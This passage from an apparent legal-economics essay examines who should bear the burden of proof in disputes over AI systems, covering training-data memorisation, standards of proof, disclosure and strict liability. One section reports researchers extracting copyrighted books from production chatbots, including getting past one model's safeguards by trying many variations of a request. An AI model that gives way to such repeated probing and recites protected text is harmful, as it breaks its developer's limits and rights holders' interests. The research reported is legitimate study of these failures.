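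Image models also memorise selectively. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and found about 100 near-copies among the 175 million results. The London finding therefore shouldn't be treated as a general rule that image models store nothing. Stable Diffusion's early weights occupy about 3.4 gigabytes, against some 220 terabytes for the collection of images behind them, so the model can hold at most a tiny fraction of the collection, but a claimant whose photograph was in that fraction could prove that the model had stored it.

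### When a model refuses to recite

Calculating exact probabilities requires the weights, or at least the model's token probabilities. Challengers of commercial chatbots usually have neither, and the chatbots often have filters against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether outsiders can extract books anyway. They gave each system the opening of a book, repeatedly asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages.

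Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 returned 70 per cent, without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 96 per cent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards by trying many variations of the request. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and refused to continue after about 4 per cent. The researchers used different settings for each system, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems by how much they have memorised.

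The result for GPT-4.1 shows why failing to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. The model may not have memorised the book, or may have memorised it but refused to recite it. A developer who wants to rely on such a failure in court should run the probability test on the weights, where a refusal is less likely to conceal memorised text, and let the other side's expert choose the passages. Even then, a low score shows only that the model is unlikely to produce those words after those openings.

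## How the costs of proof and of error bear on who should prove

In the diesel and copyright cases, judges decided who had to prove what mainly by interpreting legislation. Economists and some legal scholars ask instead which rule would minimise the combined burden on society of the expense of producing evidence and the harm from wrong decisions. Their models are simple enough to work through by hand, but they don't all favour the same side.

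### How sure a court should be

A court can wrongly find that the hiring model uses age, or it can miss the fact that it does. Suppose, as an invented figure, that missing a real fault does three times as much harm as finding one that isn't there. If the probability of a fault is p, a ruling for the vendor has an expected cost of 3p and a ruling for the applicant has an expected cost of 1 − p. The applicant should win if 3p is larger, which happens when p is above 25 per cent. In general, if missing a fault costs r times as much as wrongly finding one, the court should find a fault when

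p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

The law professor John Kaplan published a version of this formula in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains it for philosophy students. If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the ordinary civil standard.

Lowering the standard of proof can help a challenger more than moving the burden of persuasion. If the applicant has to show only a 25 per cent probability that the model uses age, the vendor has to show at least a 75 per cent probability that the model ignores it. If the court instead kept the 50 per cent standard and moved the burden to the vendor, the vendor would only have to show a probability slightly above 50 per cent.

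Courts usually treat the two errors in a civil case as equally costly, because a wrong award takes from one party what a wrong refusal denies the other. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, argues that this counts the wrong costs, since a ruling also affects what other firms do. His example is an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. The drug provides $300 million of benefit to the women who take it and, if it is harmful, does $1 billion of damage. Wrongly holding the maker liable deters similar drugs and loses the $300 million benefit. Wrongly clearing the maker leads to a net loss of $700 million, which is the damage minus the benefit. The ratio of the second loss to the first, r, is about 2.3, so the court should hold the maker liable if the probability of harm is above 30 per cent. A court that put the probability at 45 per cent should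 therefore find against the maker, even though the drug is probably safe.

A threshold this low produces many wrong findings. Page imagines 1,000 such cases. The court puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent in 300 of them, 40 per cent in 500 and 80 per cent in 200. With a 30 per cent threshold, it can expect to condemn 340 safe drugs and clear 30 harmful ones. With a 50 per cent threshold, it can expect to condemn 40 safe drugs and clear 230 harmful ones. The higher threshold produces fewer errors in total, but at Page's prices its errors cost $173 billion, compared with $123 billion for the lower one.

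The value of r depends on what the court is deciding. It is probably close to 1 if a rejected applicant only wants compensation, but it is higher if the ruling determines whether a model keeps screening a million people a year. In a theft trial that depends on a computer record, the more serious error is to miss a fault in the computer. If convicting an innocent sub-postmaster is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should acquit once there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the software caused the shortfall. The formula therefore supports requiring whoever relies on a system in a criminal case to show that it works.

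Weighing the harm from each kind of error also supports requiring proof before release when a system could do enormous harm. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) compares licensing to medical treatment, where a doctor weighs both the likelihood of a diagnosis and the consequences of being wrong. An examiner should want to be surer about someone who will drive hazardous cargo than about an ordinary driver. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a dangerous AI model does 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. A regulator should then refuse any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. A search for misalignment that found nothing would justify approval if good oversight had cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, but not if weak oversight had left it at 4 per cent. For most hiring models the ratio is far below 99, so the same argument supports a much weaker demand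 for proof.

### Which side can prove its case more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997) model the burden of production in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, asking which side should have to produce evidence. They assume that both sides have access to the same evidence, that it settles the question, and that both know what it shows.

If the challenger has the burden, the challenger pays to present the evidence only when it shows a fault. The developer presents nothing, because it wins by default if the system is sound and can't win if it isn't. If the developer has the burden, it pays only when the evidence shows that the system is sound, and the challenger presents nothing. The right side wins under either rule, so the better rule is the cheaper one. The challenger should have the burden if

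p × challenger's cost < (1 − p) × developer's cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of disputed models have a fault, that proving a fault would cost a challenger £500,000, and that proving a model sound would cost a developer £50,000. If challengers have the burden, they spend £500,000 in the 10 per cent of cases with a fault, an average of £50,000 across all cases. If developers have it, they spend £50,000 in the other 90 per cent, an average of £45,000, so the developer should have the burden. If proving a fault cost £300,000 instead, the average with the burden on challengers would fall to £30,000, and the challenger should have it.

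This supports the ordinary rule more than one might expect. If only one disputed model in ten is faulty, putting the burden on developers requires nine proofs that a model is sound for every proof of a fault it saves. The burden should therefore move to developers only if proof costs challengers more than nine times what it costs developers. Hay and Spier think plaintiffs normally have to prove their case largely because most people obey the law most of the time.

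The formula also supports giving challengers access. Hay and Spier count the expense of disclosure as part of the cost of proof, including the time a challenger spends searching files that turn out to be useless. If cheap query access cut the applicant's cost from £500,000 to £300,000, the court would have no reason to move the burden.

Early evidence of a fault strengthens the case for placing the burden on the developer. Suppose a cheap screening test flags 80 per cent of faulty models and 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them faulty, it flags 80 faulty models and 90 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 47 per cent chance of being faulty. The developer should then have the burden if the challenger's costs are more than about 1.1 times the developer's. Hay and Spier explain *res ipsa loquitur* in much the same way. The result supports moving the burden after a basic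 showing, as the court did in *Danfoss*.

Moving the burden to developers without first requiring a basic showing from challengers could be expensive, because the rule affects who sues. A developer that would have to spend £50,000 proving its innocence might pay nearly that much to settle a baseless claim. If one of ten claims is sound, putting the burden on challengers costs £500,000 in total, while putting it on developers costs £450,000, or £50,000 for each of the nine baseless claims. If the second rule attracts ten more baseless claims, its cost rises to £950,000.

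Some law already follows the cost argument. Under an American patent statute, once a patent owner makes a threshold showing, the accused infringer must prove that it made its product by a process other than the patented one. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI models built from other models. The claimant would have to show that a court had ruled against the earlier model and that the new one derived principally from it. The developer would then have to prove that its model was clean, because only the developer has the training records.

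Those records are also a problem for Hay and Spier's model, which assumes that both sides can get the evidence. Cen and colleagues found that many challengers can't get it at any price until a court orders disclosure. The case for moving the burden to the developer is much stronger if the developer can prove the point, as it often can when the claim is about what a model's scores depend on. But neither side can conclusively prove how a large network works, since several explanations may fit it equally well. On a claim about mechanism, whoever has the burden is likely to lose however much they spend. A court then can't use the cost of proof to decide who should have the burden, and has to compare the costs of error.

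### What a developer's silence shows

If a developer has the chance to clear itself by producing a record and doesn't, the record probably wouldn't clear it. In Hay and Spier's model this inference is certain, so the developer's silence decides the case whether the standard of proof is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Real developers also stay silent to protect secrets, to save money, or because they have no record.

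Of the 170 models that the screening test flagged, 80 are faulty and 90 are sound. Suppose that developers withhold their records for 70 per cent of the faulty models and 10 per cent of the sound ones, which is 56 faulty models and 9 sound ones. A flagged model whose developer withholds records then has an 86 per cent chance of being faulty, compared with 47 per cent for all flagged models. If developers withhold records for 60 per cent of the sound models instead, that adds up to 54 sound models, and the chance of a fault when records are withheld is only 51 per cent.

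The calculation assumes that, among sound models and among faulty ones, developers are equally likely to keep quiet whether their model passes or fails the test. That may be wrong, because a developer whose sound model has failed has more reason to worry about how its records will look. If 40 per cent of those developers kept quiet instead of 10 per cent, silence would raise the chance of a fault to 61 per cent, not 86.

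Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, shows that silence stops being conclusive when nobody can check what the parties know, and that the decision should then depend on how well informed each side is. In an example from Demougin and Fluet (2007), *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, a claimant's opening evidence puts the odds that the defendant was careless at about 1.7 to one if both sides are equally likely to have further evidence. If the defendant has an 80 per cent chance of having it and the claimant a 60 per cent chance, and neither produces any, the odds rise to 3.1 to one. If the chances are reversed, the odds fall to just below even. The burden therefore tends to belong with the better-informed side, which in a dispute over an AI system is usually the developer.

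Courts may not reach this result by themselves. Demougin and Fluet show that a court's habits can be self-sustaining, even when they are the wrong ones. If judges don't hold silence against developers, those with good evidence have no reason to spend money presenting it, so silence reveals little. If judges treat silence as suspicious, developers with good evidence present it, and those who stay silent look worse. A legislature can fix this with a rule about who has the burden of proof. A judge can also fix it during a case by announcing who will lose unless more evidence is presented, as German judges sometimes do.

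Jurors may need such a rule even more. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the recipients were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. A jury decides one case and gets no feedback. This is a reason to prefer written presumptions, like those in the EU Product Liability Directive, to leaving each jury to decide what silence means.

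### When nobody agrees on the starting probability

All these results assume that 10 per cent of hiring models use age, but nobody knows the true share. If it is 2 per cent, a flagged model has a 14 per cent chance of being faulty. If it is 30 per cent, the chance is 77 per cent. A vendor and an applicant who agree on the test results could therefore still disagree about who should win, because they assume different shares.

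Demougin and Fluet would have courts ignore the starting figure and treat a fault as equally likely as not before hearing the evidence. With only the screening test as evidence, the chance of a fault would then be 89 per cent. They defend this as a way to encourage care, not as an estimate of the truth. A vendor can't change how many other vendors are careless, but it can change what a test of its own model is likely to show. However, if only a tenth of models are faulty, a court that took this approach and relied on the test alone would rule against 90 sound models for every 80 faulty ones. That might be acceptable for an order to retest a model, but hardly for a finding that somebody discriminated.

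When experts disagree about a probability, a court can also go wrong by adopting the figure of whichever expert it finds more convincing. Suppose the applicant's expert puts the chance of a fault at 80 per cent, the vendor's expert puts it at 20, and the judge finds the vendor's expert slightly more convincing. Page points out that the judge's own estimate should then be about 45 per cent, because the other expert is nearly as credible. With a threshold of 25 or 30 per cent, the applicant should win, but would lose if the judge simply adopted the 20 per cent figure.

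### Effects on behaviour before any dispute

Kaplow's main argument is that a court's standard of proof matters mostly because it affects what people do before anyone sues. Lowering the standard raises the expected penalty both for harmful conduct and for harmless conduct that might look harmful, so it deters some of each. The right standard balances these two effects, neither of which depends directly on whether a particular defendant is probably at fault.

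Suppose, with invented figures, that a slightly lower standard of proof leads 20 vendors to spend £100,000 each repairing models that would each have done £300,000 of harm. Society gains £4 million after repair costs. The change is still worth making if it also leads 30 vendors to withdraw sound models worth £100,000 each, a loss of £3 million, but not if 50 vendors do so, a loss of £5 million. If nearly every vendor already tests for age effects, the lower standard can prevent little harm and may only drive sound products off the market.

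A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of wrong findings. Suppose vendors offer 100 sound models and courts wrongly condemn 10 per cent of them, or 10 models. If a stricter standard halves that rate but encourages vendors to offer 300 sound models, courts wrongly condemn 15.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, also looks at behaviour before a dispute and favours the ordinary rule. He finds that when a dispute is about what one party did, putting the burden of proof on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. Hay and Spier's model suggests that one reason is that a careless developer pays damages under either rule, but a careful one that has to prove its care also pays for the proof. If a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of a dispute that costs £50,000 to answer, moving the burden to the developer adds an expected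 £5,000 to the cost of being careful.

That effect is small compared with what happens when challengers can't prove real faults, because vendors then have very little reason under the ordinary rule to repair them. So the argument supports leaving the burden on challengers only if they also get enough access to prove the faults that exist.

Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, object that courts could never gather the information that Kaplow's thresholds require. Kaplow accepts that the necessary evidence isn't readily available. A judge in a case like *Mobley* would have to estimate how many vendors are close to withdrawing their products, which neither side can prove. The objection is persuasive for individual trials but weaker for a legislature or regulator setting a rule for a whole class of systems, which can commission studies and change the rule if it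 turns out badly.

Allen and Stein would have courts choose the account that best explains the evidence, without using numbers. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, keeps the numbers but compares the two sides' accounts with each other instead of with a 50 per cent threshold. This would help an applicant who has to prove several things. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the hiring model depends on graduation year, but only a 48 per cent chance that it uses the year to estimate age. The applicant's full account then falls short of the 50 per cent threshold. But the vendor's account that the model uses the year to judge how recent someone's training is has a probability of at most 32 per cent, and its account that the model ignores the year has a probability of 20 per cent. The applicant's account is more probable than either, so the applicant would win under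 Cheng's approach.

### When the developer decides what to record

Developers decide much of what evidence there is to find, whereas the models of silence assume the evidence already exists. If a court draws an inference only against parties that probably have the evidence, a developer can protect itself by not keeping any. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that requiring proof of recklessness or worse may lead developers not to investigate what their models output or why. As Wagner argued, chemical makers had the same reason not to test their products.

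Firms that do investigate may hide the results. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this in insurance against cyberattacks, where firms hide investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so other firms don't learn from the attack. It recommends disclosure requirements and anonymous reporting of incidents to a government database.

Putting the burden of proof on developers would give them a reason to keep records. *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020) notes that companies would then have to track and document their models very clearly. But a developer that expects to have to prove its model sound has most reason to keep the tests that went well. A law that specifies what to record avoids this problem and makes silence stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose 60 per cent of developers of sound models stay silent, mostly because they have no logs, and a duty to keep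 logs cuts this to 10 per cent. In the screening example, the probability that a silent developer's model is faulty would then be 86 per cent instead of 51.

Such a duty is costly because every developer has to keep logs, though few ever need them in court. If 1,000 vendors each spend £5,000 a year on logs and 20 of them face a dispute, the logs cost £250,000 per dispute, several times the expense that Hay and Spier's formula is meant to save. Logs also help developers find and repair faults, so the duty may still be worthwhile, particularly for systems that can injure people. This is a reason to set some requirements before release, even if courts decide everything else afterwards.

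### Liability without fault

Strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm however careful it was, avoids much of the argument about who should prove fault. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that the claimant would only have to prove that a risk the defendant is responsible for led to harm. Strict liability also gives a developer less reason to hide an internal investigation, because evidence of carelessness would no longer decide the case.

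According to Page, the claimant still has to prove that there was an injury, how much damage it did, and that the defendant's activity caused it. The woman with the insulin pump would have to show that the pump's overdose caused her seizure, but not that its neural network was defective or that the manufacturer should have known. Her case would be much easier to prove, because the dose history and her medical records may be enough.

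The rejected applicant would gain much less. A seizure is plainly a harm, but the law should compensate the harm of a rejection only if something was wrong with the rejection. If vendors were liable for every rejection, nobody could sell a hiring model. Making vendors strictly liable for using age would spare the applicant from proving purpose, but the applicant would still have to show that the score depended on age.

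Strict liability may also only postpone the dispute. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think a user or operator who has to pay the victim would very likely try to recover the money from the companies that supplied the system or its components. That claim could depend on proof of fault or a defect. If a hospital had paid the woman under such a rule, it might have to show what went wrong inside the pump. It would probably have more money and better experts than she did, and it could have insisted on access to the logs when it bought the pump.
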